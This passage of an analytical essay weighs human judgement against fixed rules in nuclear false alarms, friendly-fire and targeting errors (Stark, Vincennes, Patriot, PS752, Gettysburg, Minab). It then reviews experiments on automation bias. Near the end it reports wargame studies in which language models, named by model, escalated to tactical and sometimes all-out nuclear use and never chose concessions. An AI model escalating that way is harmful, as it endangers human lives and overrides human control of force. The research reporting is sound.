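Bordne later told the disarmament campaigner Aaron Tovish that all the codes in the order had matched. According to Tovish's article *The Okinawa Missiles of October*, published by World Beyond War, a match required the captain to open an envelope containing the targets and launch keys. Bordne's captain, William Bassett, did so and then refused to launch. According to Alert 5, a military news site, he was suspicious because US forces were not at their highest alert and some of the targets were not Russian. When a lieutenant at another site went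 ahead with the launch, Bassett sent two armed men to stop him. He then asked the major to confirm or cancel the order, and the major cancelled it.

The Intercept's *How One Air Force Captain Saved the World From Accidental Nuclear War* (2015) helped spread the story, but almost nothing supports it. Bassett is dead. Stars and Stripes' *Cold War missileers refute Okinawa near launch* reports interviews with six other airmen from the Okinawa missile sites, who all disputed the story. One, who had served on a team that reviewed the launch crews' work, said his team would have been "neck-deep" in any investigation. Another said Bordne could not have known the targets. Ota relied on an unnamed crew member for confirmation, but this man told the newspaper he had been in the power room and knew nothing about an order until Bordne told him.

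Air Force historians found no record of the event. Scott Sagan, a political scientist who wrote a book on nuclear accidents, cautioned that this proves little, since organisations sometimes cover up embarrassing events. The story could still be true, but no argument about rules and judgement should depend on it.

### Fifty silent missiles in Wyoming

On 23 October 2010, the crews of five launch control centres at an Air Force base in Wyoming lost contact with all 50 of their Minuteman missiles for nearly 45 minutes. Their screens showed only that the missiles were "down". The public accounts do not include the rule for such a case, but an airborne launch crew could have taken over if the president had ordered a strike.

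When launch control centres lost contact with their missiles, the crews treated the silence as a fault. *No Significant Threat From Missile Glitch, Officials Say* (Cronk, 2010) reports that security forces checked every launch site by camera and then spent several hours inspecting the sites in person. The control centres normally take turns to communicate with the missiles, but a badly seated circuit card had made one centre transmit out of turn, which jammed the line for the rest.

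Officials said back-up systems had kept the missiles safe and under control. Borja is less reassured because the control centres could not send the continuous signal that normally blocks launch commands from the aircraft. If someone had imitated the aircraft's command during the fault, the crews on the ground could not have stopped a launch, though an impostor would presumably also have needed the secret codes.

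A loose card caused the 2010 fault, and Borja cites an official report that traced similar trouble in 1998 to another loose card. Some of the recommendations made then might have prevented or shortened the 2010 fault, but the Air Force never carried them out. In 2011 it spent more than $10 million on repairs and improvements.

### Did anyone break a rule?

Petrov's job was to assess the warning, and he reported his assessment. The American officers in 1980 also followed their procedures. Yet Petrov is the usual example of a man who defied the rules. NTI's *The Man Who Saved the World* credits him with a gut feeling and says that he acted "despite protocol". According to RFE/RL, the US-funded broadcaster, his superiors first praised his decision and later reprimanded him over paperwork.

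Arkhipov seems to have upheld a rule. No order from Moscow had reached B-59, and nobody reports a hole in its hull, so Savitsky had no authority to fire the nuclear torpedo under either Mozgovoi's or Ketov's version of the instructions. Burr and Blanton recount a similar case on B-130, another of the four submarines. When its captain ordered his torpedoes prepared, the officer guarding the nuclear one warned him that arming it required permission from headquarters. The captain later told his subordinates that he had never intended to use it.

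On B-59, Arkhipov's judgement removed the danger that Savitsky's had created. Savitsky's reading of the situation was understandable, because he had heard explosions for hours, could not reach Moscow and knew that a crisis was under way. Arkhipov was aboard by luck, since the brigade's staff had spread themselves among the four submarines. The written rule for conventional weapons offered little protection, because it left the captain to decide whether he was under attack. Arkhipov said that using the weapons depended on how one read the situation.

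The only people who clearly disobeyed an authenticated launch order are the crew in Bordne's story, which has the weakest evidence of all.

In the other cases, people judged the warnings largely by checking them against other evidence. In June 1980, officers could compare NORAD's messages with data that came directly from the sensors, and Petrov could ask what the radars showed. In Ketov's version, Arkhipov could simply look at the American ships. Orlov says Savitsky called for the torpedo while submerged, when he had no comparable check.

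The best argument for judgement is that somebody still had to interpret the checks. The rising moon fooled an American radar in 1960, and other false warnings came from sunlight on clouds, exercise data and a faulty chip that produced twos. Nobody writing a checklist would have listed all of these causes. The officers in 1980 recognised that the reported attack made no sense, although nobody had told them what that fault would look like. Hart and Goldwater thought that duty officers would need checklists under the pressure of a real attack, but doubted that anyone could write one for every situation.

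### Missing cases

All the known cases ended without nuclear war. If one had ended in a large nuclear war, there might be nobody left to write about it. Because of this selection effect, the outcomes alone don't show whether the officers' judgement was good or bad.

The absence of nuclear war is weak evidence that the risk was low. If B-59, the June 1980 alarm and Petrov's alarm had each carried a 20% chance of nuclear war, the world would still have had about a 51% chance of surviving all three. At 1% each, the chance would have been 97%, which is less than twice as high. Survivorship bias weakens the evidence further, because a nuclear war would have killed historians who could have recorded it.

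Secrecy and publicity also affect the sample. The Soviet cases stayed hidden until the 1990s, and others may still be secret. Hart and Goldwater found that NORAD had kept no records of false data from equipment faults before June 1980, though its spokesmen thought such faults happened two or three times a year. Stories about a lone hero spread more easily than stories about a routine check. People also tend to remember failures of judgement as a different kind of event. In the same month as Petrov's alarm, for example, Soviet officers mistook a Korean airliner for an American spy plane and had it shot down, killing all 269 people on board.

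The senators' counts are more useful because they include the uneventful cases. From January 1979 to June 1980, the command posts held 3,703 routine missile display conferences and another 147 about possible threats to North America. Four alarms led to threat assessment conferences: those of November 1979 and June 1980, one caused by a falling rocket body, and one caused by a Soviet training launch. These figures suggest the procedures usually stopped a false alarm early.

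No real attack occurred during these false alarms, so they cannot show how well the same officers would have recognised one. An officer who dismissed every warning without looking at it would have been right every time. Hart and Goldwater asked whether the command posts could have coped if a real attack had followed the stray data in June 1980.

The cases therefore cannot show whether people or fixed rules make fewer mistakes overall, but they are better evidence about particular rules. A rule to launch missiles on any indication of attack would have caused two launches in one week of June 1980. Strategic Air Command's rule to start the bombers' engines on any indication made crews start them needlessly just as often, but the crews switched them off again. The command still changed the rule so that, under most conditions, the duty officer first had to compare NORAD's data with data from the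 sensors themselves. This check took a little time, but it reduced the number of false alerts that Soviet leaders might notice and misread.

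## What happened when crews had to identify targets from bad data?

Unlike the officers who dealt with false nuclear warnings, crews defending ships and bases in a conventional war face real attacks. Some of the contacts on their screens are missiles, and they may have only minutes or seconds to decide whether to fire. Several of these decisions since 1987 have gone badly wrong, either because crews fired on something harmless or because they failed to respond to a real attack. Official investigators often had recorded data, so the evidence is generally better than for B-59 or Petrov.

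### USS Stark and USS Vincennes

On the evening of 17 May 1987, during the war between Iran and Iraq, an Iraqi jet flew down the Persian Gulf towards the American frigate Stark. The crew knew about it well in advance. Iraqi jets often flew there to attack ships trading with Iran, and Iraq was not hostile to the United States. According to the Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral Grant Sharp, the crew missed the jet's turn towards the ship about four minutes before the first missile hit. Operators picked up the jet's radar and the crew challenged the pilot by radio, but nobody fired, and the Phalanx gun stayed on standby. Two missiles struck the ship and 37 sailors died.

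The rules of engagement allowed the captain to fire in self-defence at an aircraft that showed hostile intent, without waiting for it to shoot first. Sharp's inquiry blamed the captain and his watch officers for letting the ship's readiness slip so far that the crew could not defend it.

After the attack on the Stark, the Navy stressed to its captains in the Gulf that they did not have to wait to be hit before firing. On 3 July 1988 the cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Strait of Hormuz when an aircraft took off from Bandar Abbas, a joint civilian and military airport. Captain Will Rogers decided to fire about three minutes and forty seconds after learning of a possible threat. The Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655, which was on its way to Dubai, and killed all 290 people on board.

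The investigation, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, had tapes from the ship's Aegis combat system that showed an aircraft climbing steadily and transmitting a civilian code. But the crew had told Rogers that it was an F-14 fighter, after an operator briefly saw a code associated with Iranian military aircraft. Others then called out that it was descending and speeding up towards the ship. The aircraft did not answer the ship's radio warnings, most of which went out on a military frequency that airliners do not monitor. Fogarty thought that stress and "unconscious distortion of data" might have played a major role, with the crew making what it saw fit the attack it expected. The captain of a nearby frigate, the Sides, had been following the same aircraft and judged that it was no threat.

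Fogarty found that Rogers had acted reasonably on what his crew told him. But the published report left out the fact that the cruiser was inside Iranian territorial waters, which Admiral William Crowe, the former chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, acknowledged in 1992.

Pressure after the attack on the Stark probably lowered the threshold for firing, but the rules explain less about the two errors than they seem to. A captain could have fired at an apparent F-14 under the rules of 1987, and the sterner guidance of 1988 would not have helped the Stark's crew, which had missed the jet's turn. Both crews misjudged the aircraft, and each leaned towards what it already believed. The Stark's crew expected another harmless Iraqi flight, while the Vincennes was already in a gun battle.

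### Patriot batteries in Iraq

In both cases the ship's equipment supplied useful information that people missed or misread. The US Army's Patriot air-defence batteries had the opposite problem during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Patriot software sorts each radar track into a category, such as aircraft or ballistic missile, and recommends whether to engage. In automatic mode it can fire unless an operator stops it, an arrangement known as having a human "on the loop".

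On 23 March 2003, a British Tornado was returning to its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The battery's crew had about one minute to respond. They sent an electronic identification query, got no reply and fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed, killing both airmen aboard.

The Royal Air Force's board of inquiry thought the Tornado's identification equipment had probably failed. It also found that some of the battery's communications equipment was still on its way, so the crew could not easily draw on the wider radar picture. The board's most important criticism was of the software's criteria for identifying anti-radiation missiles, which an aircraft coming in to land could meet. Programmers had written them to cover many kinds of missile from around the world, when they could have fitted them more closely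 to the threat from Iraq.

Ten days later a Patriot battery shot down an American F/A-18 over Iraq after the battery's system reported a ballistic missile. The pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White, died. Paul Scharre, a former Pentagon official, writes in *Army of None* (2018) that the crew had received an order to bring their launchers to "ready". Nobody had ordered them to fire, but the system was in automatic mode and engaged the target once the launchers were ready.

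The Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, reviewed Patriot's performance and reported in 2005 that the system had operated largely automatically and that the Army had trained operators to trust the software. Those conditions are likely to produce automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The board also pointed out that coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, while Patriot crews engaged only nine Iraqi missiles.

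With so many friendly flights, a troubling share of even a very good classifier's alarms will be false. Suppose it mistakes one friendly sortie in 10,000 for a missile and never misses a real one. It would raise about four false alarms and nine correct ones, so nearly a third of its warnings would be wrong. The actual record was somewhat better, with two allied aircraft among the eleven targets that Patriot crews engaged.

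An instruction to trust the machine would have helped the crew of the Vincennes, where the recorded data were right, but such an instruction did harm in Iraq. A crew needs to know how often the same kind of alarm from the same machine has been correct in similar traffic. The people who write the crew's procedures can work this out, but few crews can do so in a minute.

### Flight PS752

Early on 8 January 2020, hours after Iran fired missiles at American bases in Iraq, an Iranian air-defence unit near Tehran shot down a Ukrainian airliner that had just taken off. All 176 people on board died. Iran's forces were expecting retaliation, but the authorities had left the airspace open to civilian flights.

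Iran's accident investigators wrote in their 2021 final report that the unit had moved its launcher and not realigned it, so its bearings were wrong by more than 100 degrees. An airliner climbing away from the airport therefore appeared to be approaching from another direction. The operator tried to report the target to his command centre, but the message did not get through. About twenty seconds later, and less than a minute after first detecting the aircraft, he fired without approval. He fired a second missile about half a minute later.

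According to the same report, a fixed rule barred operators from firing if they could not reach the centre and had received no order to fire. Following the rule would have saved everyone on board, even though the radar picture was wrong and the link was down.

This is Iran's account of its own forces, and it places most of the fault on one unit. A Canadian government forensic team found no evidence that anyone had planned the shootdown, but it criticised Iran for offering little proof of its account and for failing to close the airspace. A rule against firing when communications are lost gives weak protection if commanders have also told their crews to expect an attack at any moment. Little is public about what the unit's commanders had told it that night.

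### USS Gettysburg

The cruiser Gettysburg fired at two American F/A-18 fighters over the Red Sea shortly before 2 a.m. local time on 22 December 2024. The first missile brought down one jet, but its two crew members had ejected just in time and nobody died. The second missile passed one or two aircraft lengths behind the other jet and fell into the sea. Air Force Times (2025), citing the Navy's investigation, reports that the ship had also targeted a third jet but did not fire at it.

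The jets belonged to the carrier Harry S. Truman, which the Gettysburg was there to protect. Hours earlier, the carrier had launched its first strikes on the Houthis, the movement that controls much of Yemen, and the Houthis had responded with drones and anti-ship missiles sooner than the cruiser's crew expected. According to *How USS Gettysburg Ended Up Shooting Down A Navy F/A-18 Super Hornet*, an account by the defence news site TWZ, the first jet was coming in to land when the cruiser's crew mistook it for one of those missiles.

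Two systems should have prevented this. Identification friend or foe, or IFF, sends a radio query that friendly aircraft answer automatically. Link 16 is a data network through which ships and aircraft share their positions. Both had been unreliable on the Gettysburg for weeks. The IFF display sometimes showed old information or failed to match its replies to the tracks from other sensors, and Link 16 had been down that evening from about six until just after nine. The ship had also reduced its main radar's coverage to let a helicopter land and restored it only shortly before the shots, and the radar aircraft overhead was having radar trouble. The Aviationist's *U.S. Navy Releases Findings of Investigation on USS Truman’s Eventful Deployment* (2025) reports that no mechanical failure contributed, but that seems to conflict with the passages of the investigation that TWZ quotes.

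The sailors on watch did not know that the IFF was failing, because nobody had properly reported the faults up the chain of command. Their ignorance of the faults mattered more than the faults themselves. Suppose, with invented figures, that the crew initially puts the chance that a contact is a missile at 1 in 11. A missile never answers an IFF query. If the equipment works and only 1% of friendly jets fail to answer, silence raises the chance of a missile to about 91%. If the equipment is faulty and gets no answer from half of all friendly jets, silence raises it to only about 17%. The screen looks the same in both cases, but a sensible crew might fire in the first and should hold fire in the second.

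The crew was also missing information that other Americans had. The air-defence plan for the night had not been fully approved or sent to every unit, and the Gettysburg had taken no part in planning the strikes. When the Houthis responded early, the strike group reassigned some of the strike aircraft to defend the ships. The cruiser's captain, Justin Hodges, told investigators that this surprised him, and he had called his superiors to voice concern. Some radio messages went unacknowledged as the aircraft returned. Watchstanders on the Gettysburg came to believe that every friendly aircraft had already landed, and they mislabelled the two jets "unknown" instead of "friendly". If all the friendly aircraft had landed, a fast object heading for the carrier would almost certainly have been hostile.

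The ships had little practice together. The Gettysburg spent only seven of the 45 days before the shootdown with the strike group. An official in the group told investigators that they had needed a longer period of joint training to find out what did not work and try something else. In *Navy releases Harry S. Truman Carrier Strike Group investigations* (2025), U.S. Fleet Forces Command blames a lack of integrated training, of cohesion across the group and of "forceful backup" on the cruiser. The last of these means that sailors did not press the captain hard enough when something looked wrong.

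The group was no better at stopping the engagement. Someone radioed "Stop shooting at us", but the strike group's watch officer did not order a ceasefire for almost five minutes. An order could hardly have saved the first jet, but a quick one might have prevented the second shot, which came about a minute later. The second jet's crew survived only because the missile ran out of thrust.

The investigators found that Hodges's decision to shoot "was wrong when measured against the totality of information available" to him. They accepted that earlier actions, some beyond his control, had constrained him, and that his team could not help him recover from "low situational awareness". They still held him responsible, partly because he could have understood and reduced the problems with the equipment and the crew. Breaking Defense's *Navy blames crew, training for losing F-18s, other mishaps* (2025)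 quotes the decision as neither "reasonable" nor "prudent", while TWZ quotes the first word as "responsible". Breaking Defense also reports that the investigators criticised the crew's over-reliance on the ship's technology. According to The Washington Times (2025), they found that "multiple data points" should have shown that the jets were friendly.

The public cannot fully check this verdict, because the Navy blacked out many of the conclusions and the published accounts do not give the rules of engagement in force. A Navy surface officer told TWZ that key members of the crew had failed to carry out steps that would have prevented the shots. If so, the procedures were adequate. But a procedure that relies on an IFF reply is reliable only if the crew knows whether the IFF is working.

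The finding against Hodges seems fair if it covers the whole deployment. It is less convincing as a judgement on the final minute, when he relied on information that several other people had helped to get wrong. His superior, Vice Admiral George Wikoff, came close to conceding this when he wrote that he had failed to assess the total risk building up in the strike group, and that an accurate assessment would have inspired "a questioning attitude". Hodges left the ship in January 2025. Air Force Times says he was relieved of his post, while The Washington Times reports that he left after a standard tour.

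Navy officials said the IFF software problem existed "across the board", not just on the Gettysburg, and that the Navy had since spent more than $55 million on faults in the Aegis system. More than thirty surface warships had taken part in the fighting, so other crews had been making similar decisions with the same hidden weakness. The Houthis had tried to attack Navy ships and aircraft more than 200 times in little over a year. Nobody has published how often crews came close to shooting down a friendly aircraft, so the one known shootdown and one near miss don't establish that the error rate was low.

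### The school in Minab

The people identifying targets had far more time at Minab, in southern Iran. On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, at least two missiles hit the Shajara Tayyiba elementary school. Airwars (2026), a group that documents civilian deaths, has identified at least 157 of the dead by name, 123 of them children aged 13 or younger. The school had just announced that it was closing because of the war, and many parents were still on their way.

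Michigan Public (2026) reported in March that the United States had opened a formal investigation after a preliminary assessment found it at fault. The investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April, according to a CNN story carried by Egypt Independent, and Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, then held on to it. In October, International Business Times UK's *Hegseth Advisers Plan to Withhold Report on US Strike* (2026) described a plan to withhold the report until after the November elections. Most of what is known about the findings therefore comes from anonymous officials. Associated Press (2026) was told that the military had evidence almost immediately that the school site had been struck.

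These accounts broadly agree about the data. The school stood on land that had once been part of a compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps, a branch of Iran's armed forces. Air Force Times cites an Amnesty International analysis of satellite images, in which a wall separating the school from the compound appears between 2013 and 2016. The Washington Post (2026) reported that images also showed separate entrances by 2016 and a play area by 2017. The school had its own website.

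According to The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets*, which summarises Los Angeles Times reporting, an American analyst noticed the change and flagged it in 2019, but in a digital tool that was not connected to the official target database. That database dates from the 1980s and relies heavily on manual updates, and its replacement is years late. Staff reviewed the building several times without correcting the entry.

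*Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) describes the Minab compound as a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose in advance from lists built up over decades, so nobody had to decide in seconds. Reviewers normally recheck such targets in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. Commanders had to distinguish military from civilian sites, but target vetting, a further check on the accuracy of the intelligence, was optional, and it is unclear whether anyone requested it. Jack Shanahan, the retired general who had objected to an automated nuclear response, told the Los Angeles Times that there was no excuse for a command that failed to verify its intelligence.

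Officials may also have overridden a rule. Three sources told CNN that the targeting software displayed warnings to re-verify old intelligence and that officials bypassed them for "expediency", according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026). If that is right, the software had given a general warning that the intelligence was old, and officials chose to act faster rather than re-verify it.

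The role of AI is still in dispute. The campaign made heavy use of the Maven Smart System, which combines intelligence from many sources. *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* (Klare, 2026) cites senior officials who say the Pentagon relied on it to identify priority targets and help choose weapons. But in March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that human error was the more likely explanation. Albergotti's sources agreed, and he argued that AI might have prevented the strike, since comparing old and new images or doing a simple internet search could have revealed the school.

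Later reports attributed a larger role to AI. *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* (Chennamkulath, 2026) summarises a Bloomberg investigation from September, in which officials familiar with the inquiry listed outdated intelligence, a wrong classification, compressed timelines and heavy reliance on AI-enabled systems. Bloomberg also reported that Maven had recommended the site as a target, according to *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (EconoTimes, 2026). That article quotes the retired general David Petraeus, who believes a human made the final decision, but he was not reporting a finding of the inquiry.

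The two versions are compatible. If a database lists a school as a military site, software that draws on it will recommend the school as a target, but the original mistake is still a human one. AI may have mattered most through its effect on the reviewers. The Decoder reports that Maven, using Anthropic's Claude model, suggested about 1,000 targets on the first day. If reviewers had the same number of hours for many more targets, they gave each one less attention, and human approval became a formality when it would have been a real check at a slower pace. Oliverio (2026), in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn*, reported that witnesses at a congressional hearing in September also warned that human approval might not be enough to ensure control. The most useful evidence would be how long anyone looked at the Minab entry, which nobody outside the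 government can yet say.

Central Command has since tightened its procedures and expanded its use of AI to check intelligence, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). That could help if the software can stop a strike until someone resolves a contradiction, but it would help much less if officials can still click past the warning. The Pentagon had also cut deeply into its programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025, although *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed* (Rose and Allam, 2026) reports that all the top commanders the Pentagon polled wanted to keep it. It is unknown whether the programme's staff would have caught the error.

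### A mistaken order in Afghanistan

The other cases in this section involve radars or databases. In *We Shot the Wrong People* (Ramos, 2026), a former Army Ranger platoon leader describes a mistake he made while working with people he trusted and could speak to. In August 2009 his platoon was twenty hours into a battle in the mountains of Khowst, in eastern Afghanistan. Radio intercepts indicated that enemy fighters were tracking the patrol and closing in. His snipers reported seeing movement through their scopes and his machine-gun team confirmed it, so he authorised them to fire. They hit the wrong location and wounded two Rangers, one of whom nearly lost his sight.

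Ramos had no reason to suspect his information, because every source agreed. But agreement among sources is much weaker evidence when they share an assumption. The intercepts showed that the enemy was near, and men who expect an enemy are more likely to see one in any movement. Ramos thinks software that combined the sensor feeds and flagged contradictions might have changed the outcome.

He nevertheless opposes letting a machine make the decision in close ground combat, mainly because ground fighting is chaotic and full of deception, whereas AI does best in structured settings with plenty of data. A child crouching by a road may be playing, hiding, hurt or planting a bomb, and soldiers work out which from context and behaviour. In his view, a computer only compares patterns and produces probabilities, so more data and computing power will not enable it to judge as soldiers do. He also stresses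 that he told his commander at once that the decision and the responsibility were his.

The point about responsibility is stronger because it does not depend on how well machines perform. The claim that AI "structurally cannot replace" human judgement in such fighting is much more ambitious. A soldier deciding whether a crouching child is dangerous is also estimating probabilities, even if he doesn't describe it that way, and tests could show whether people or machines do this better. The leader's own mistake is at best neutral evidence, since he made it despite having experience, elite troops and good communications.

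The naval and Patriot cases suggest that Ramos is too optimistic about telling targets apart at high altitude, on the open ocean and in structured airspace. He thinks it is straightforward there and accepts that autonomous weapons may work. The sky contains fewer objects than a street, but a radar track can be as ambiguous as a figure in a window when friendly jets, airliners and missiles share the airspace and the identification equipment fails.

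### Sorting the failures

Most of the cases involved more than one failure, so the table separates the one that seems to have mattered most from the others.

| Case | Time to decide | Deaths | Main failure | Other failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stark, 1987 | About 4 minutes | 37 | Bad judgement | None clear |
| Vincennes, 1988 | Under 4 minutes | 290 | Bad judgement | Bad data (a misleading code) |
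| Patriot and Tornado, 2003 | About 1 minute | 2 | Bad rule (loose criteria) | Bad data |
| Patriot and F/A-18, 2003 | Not clear | 1 | Bad data | Bad rule (automatic mode) |
| PS752, 2020 | Under 1 minute | 176 | Rule ignored | Bad data |
| Gettysburg, 2024 | Not published | 0 | Bad data | Bad judgement, rule ignored |
| Minab, 2026 | At least a day | At least 157 | Bad data | Rule reportedly ignored |
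| Ramos, 2009 | Not stated | 0 | Bad data | Bad judgement |

Some of these entries are arguable. Data come first for the Gettysburg because a crew with working IFF, or one that knew its IFF was broken, would have had a much easier decision, though the Navy would probably list the captain's judgement first. The criteria come first for the Tornado because even a functioning crew with a minute to spare had little reason to overrule them.

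Bad data appear in seven of the eight cases, and in most of those the people deciding did not know the data were bad. This weakens the usual argument for leaving the decision to the person on the spot, which is that they can see what the rule-writer could not. The Gettysburg's captain and the Iranian operator were worse informed than people elsewhere in their own forces. Undetected bad data also weaken the case for fixed rules, because a rule such as "fire if there is no IFF reply" gives the wrong result when the data are bad.

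Rules about equipment and target records would be more useful. One rule could require crews to check and announce the state of their IFF and data links at set intervals, and to treat a missing reply as meaningless while the equipment is faulty. Another could require planners to confirm any target record older than a fixed age before a strike. These rules would take little time in the final minute because crews and planners would follow them beforehand. They would probably have helped the Gettysburg and, if officials could not have bypassed them, the people who approved the strike on Minab. They would not have helped the Stark, whose crew had adequate warning and did not act on it.

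## What do experiments show about human, statistical and AI judgement?

Real incidents are a poor way to compare judgement with rules, because nobody can rerun the last minute before the Gettysburg fired with a different captain or a better checklist. Experimenters can give the same problem to many people, to a formula or to an AI model and count the mistakes. But no lives depend on the answers, and very few experiments have tested the people who would fire in a real incident.

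### Simple formulas and experts

In 1954 the American psychologist Paul Meehl published *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*, a book comparing two ways of making predictions from the same facts: an expert can read a person's file and form an overall impression, or a clerk can put a few numbers from the file into a formula. Meehl found about twenty studies that compared the two methods on questions such as whether a prisoner would break parole, and the experts had almost never beaten the formula. One likely reason is that a formula always gives the same answer to the same facts, whereas an expert may weigh them differently from one day to the next.

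*Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (William Grove and colleagues, 2000) pooled 136 studies from medicine and psychology that compared experts' judgements with formulas. Formulas were about 10% more accurate on average. They were clearly better in 33% to 47% of the studies, depending on the method of analysis, while experts were clearly better in only 6% to 16%. In the rest, they did about equally well. More experienced experts did no better against the formulas than less experienced ones.

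Meehl also gave the classic reason for overriding a formula. Suppose a formula correctly predicts that a professor goes to the cinema almost every Friday. Anyone who knows he has just broken his leg should ignore that prediction. Armed forces make the same argument when they leave officers room to act on facts that the people who wrote the rules did not foresee.

The strength of that argument depends on how often people's exceptions are correct. Robyn Dawes, David Faust and Meehl reviewed the evidence in *Clinical Versus Actuarial Judgment* (1989) and concluded that experts who were free to override a formula did so too often, introducing more errors than they corrected. This supports Schauer's worry that officers would underestimate how often their exceptions are mistaken.

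These results transfer only partly to lethal decisions. Researchers need many cases with known outcomes to build a formula, and no such set exists for genuine and forged launch orders. An enemy would also study the formula to defeat it, which patients and prisoners rarely do. Most of the comparisons measured overall accuracy, which treats false positives and false negatives as equally bad.

### When to trust an expert's intuition

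Daniel Kahneman studied the errors of intuitive judgement, while Gary Klein studied how people such as experienced firefighters make good decisions quickly. They explored their differences and largely ended up agreeing. Kahneman and Klein (2009), in *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise*, conclude that intuition deserves trust only when the situation contains regular patterns and the expert has had a real chance to learn them through long practice with prompt, clear feedback. They also warn that confidence is not a reliable sign of accuracy.

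Air defence partly meets these conditions. Operators watch many ordinary flights, which follow routes and schedules, and when an aircraft flies past they soon know it was harmless. But they rarely see a real attack, so they mostly learn what harmless aircraft look like. The Stark's crew expected an Iraqi jet to leave an American ship alone, which had been a reasonable expectation until the attack that evening. Operators can practise against attacks in simulators and get immediate feedback, but they learn only the patterns that the simulators' designers thought of.

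Officers who assess nuclear warnings have even less to learn from. American command posts held thousands of routine conferences, which gave officers good practice at recognising a test launch or a faulty sensor, but not a war. Similarly, Petrov distrusted his computer from experience, but his belief about what a first strike would look like was only a theory, since nobody had seen one.

A submarine crew gets prompt feedback on whether it followed the procedure in a drill. It probably gets very little feedback on whether a message makes sense in context, because the official success rate covers only valid orders. The crew therefore has the least chance to learn the part of the check that most needs judgement.

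A formula or an AI model would not solve this problem, since it would have no past cases to learn from either. Where nobody can acquire reliable intuition, it is better to use a rule based on how bad each error would be, which people can estimate without having seen a nuclear war.

### Does a person in the loop really judge?

Many safeguards assume that a person who must approve a machine's recommendation will catch its mistakes. Automation bias, the tendency to trust a machine's advice too much, would undermine these safeguards. So would algorithm aversion, in which people reject a machine's advice even though it is more reliable than their own judgement.

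*Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest experiment on this question in a military setting, with about 1,000 adults in each of nine countries, including the United States, Russia and China. Participants had seven or ten seconds to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country or an enemy, based on features such as the shape of its tail. An adviser then gave an opinion, and participants could change their answer. The adviser was randomly assigned to be an AI or a human analyst, well tested or still in training, and right or wrong.

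Participants changed their answer after 23% of the opinions. With an AI adviser, the estimated chance of a change was 20% for people who knew least about AI, 25% for those who knew a little more, and 16% for those who knew most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. That may be right, but the differences are modest, and changing an answer is not in itself a mistake, because good advice can lead someone to drop a wrong answer.

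Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, come closer to measuring the mistake. In May 2025 they gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. In the easier rounds, where participants could find the answer by looking carefully, cadets wrongly switched to the AI's answer in 3.9% of trials and civilians in 9.0%. Those figures include trials in which the AI was right. When it was wrong, the estimated chance of following it was about 8% for cadets and 18% for civilians.

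Cadets also paid more attention to the adviser's quality. They switched nearly twice as often for a well-tested adviser as for one still in training, while the civilians hardly distinguished between the two. Kahn and colleagues think West Point's training may explain this, although they cannot prove it. The cadets were also better at the task before receiving any advice, with 77% correct in practice against the civilians' 52%, but the gap in automation bias remained after the researchers adjusted for this.

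The study may overstate algorithm aversion. It counts cadets as rejecting correct advice in 44% of trials and civilians in 45%. But the cadets' total of 516 trials is almost exactly the number expected if the study included every easy round with AI advice, even those where the AI agreed with the cadet's first answer. If so, many of these "rejections" were cases where the person's first answer was already correct and they had no reason to switch.

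The experiment probably understates automation bias in combat. Its AI was wrong about half the time, so participants had good reason to stay alert, but a fielded system would be right far more often. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more of these errors when automation was consistently accurate than when its accuracy varied. A reviewer also needs some independent view of the target to correct a machine. The participants had one because they looked at the aircraft themselves, but the people who approved the strike on Minab apparently had an old database entry that agreed with the software. The experiment did not test errors of omission, in which nobody acts because the machine raised no alarm.

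Most public information about real targeting software concerns speed. Kahn and colleagues report that an American unit using Maven needed only twenty people to match a targeting cell that had required more than 2,000 in the 2003 invasion of Iraq. The smaller team is more efficient, but it also has far fewer people who might notice a mistake. No published test shows how often a team of twenty would catch a bad target. Slovic and Lin (2026), in *AI doesn't need 'superintelligence' or evil intent to start a nuclear war*, fear a similar problem at the top of the chain of command, where AI could overwhelm leaders with information and amplify their blind spots. Their warning is plausible, but it is an argument rather than an experimental result.

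### AI models in simulated crises

A machine's advice matters if people tend to accept it. In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making* (2024), Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues put five language models in charge of invented countries. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth and colleagues (2024) compared language models with national-security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China, and found that the models could be more aggressive. Both studies used models that are now long out of date.

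In *AI Arms and Influence*, Payne (2026) tested three later models in 21 games between two fictional nuclear powers loosely based on the Cold War rivals. Each turn, both models assessed the situation, predicted the opponent's move, announced an intended action and then chose an action, which could differ from the one announced. The choices ranged from surrender to all-out nuclear war. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield.

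Payne reports each model's results as percentages, which correspond to the following counts. Each model played 14 times, counting both sides of a game against itself.

| Model | Used tactical nuclear weapons | Threatened a strategic strike or went further | Reached all-out nuclear war |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 12 of 14 | 9 of 14 | 0 |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 11 of 14 | 4 of 14 | 1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 9 of 14 | 5 of 14 | 2, both by simulated accident |

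GPT-5.2 used tactical nuclear weapons in one of its six games without a deadline and in all eight with a deadline, so testing it only without deadlines would have made it seem cautious. No model chose any of the eight options that involved a concession, even when it was losing.

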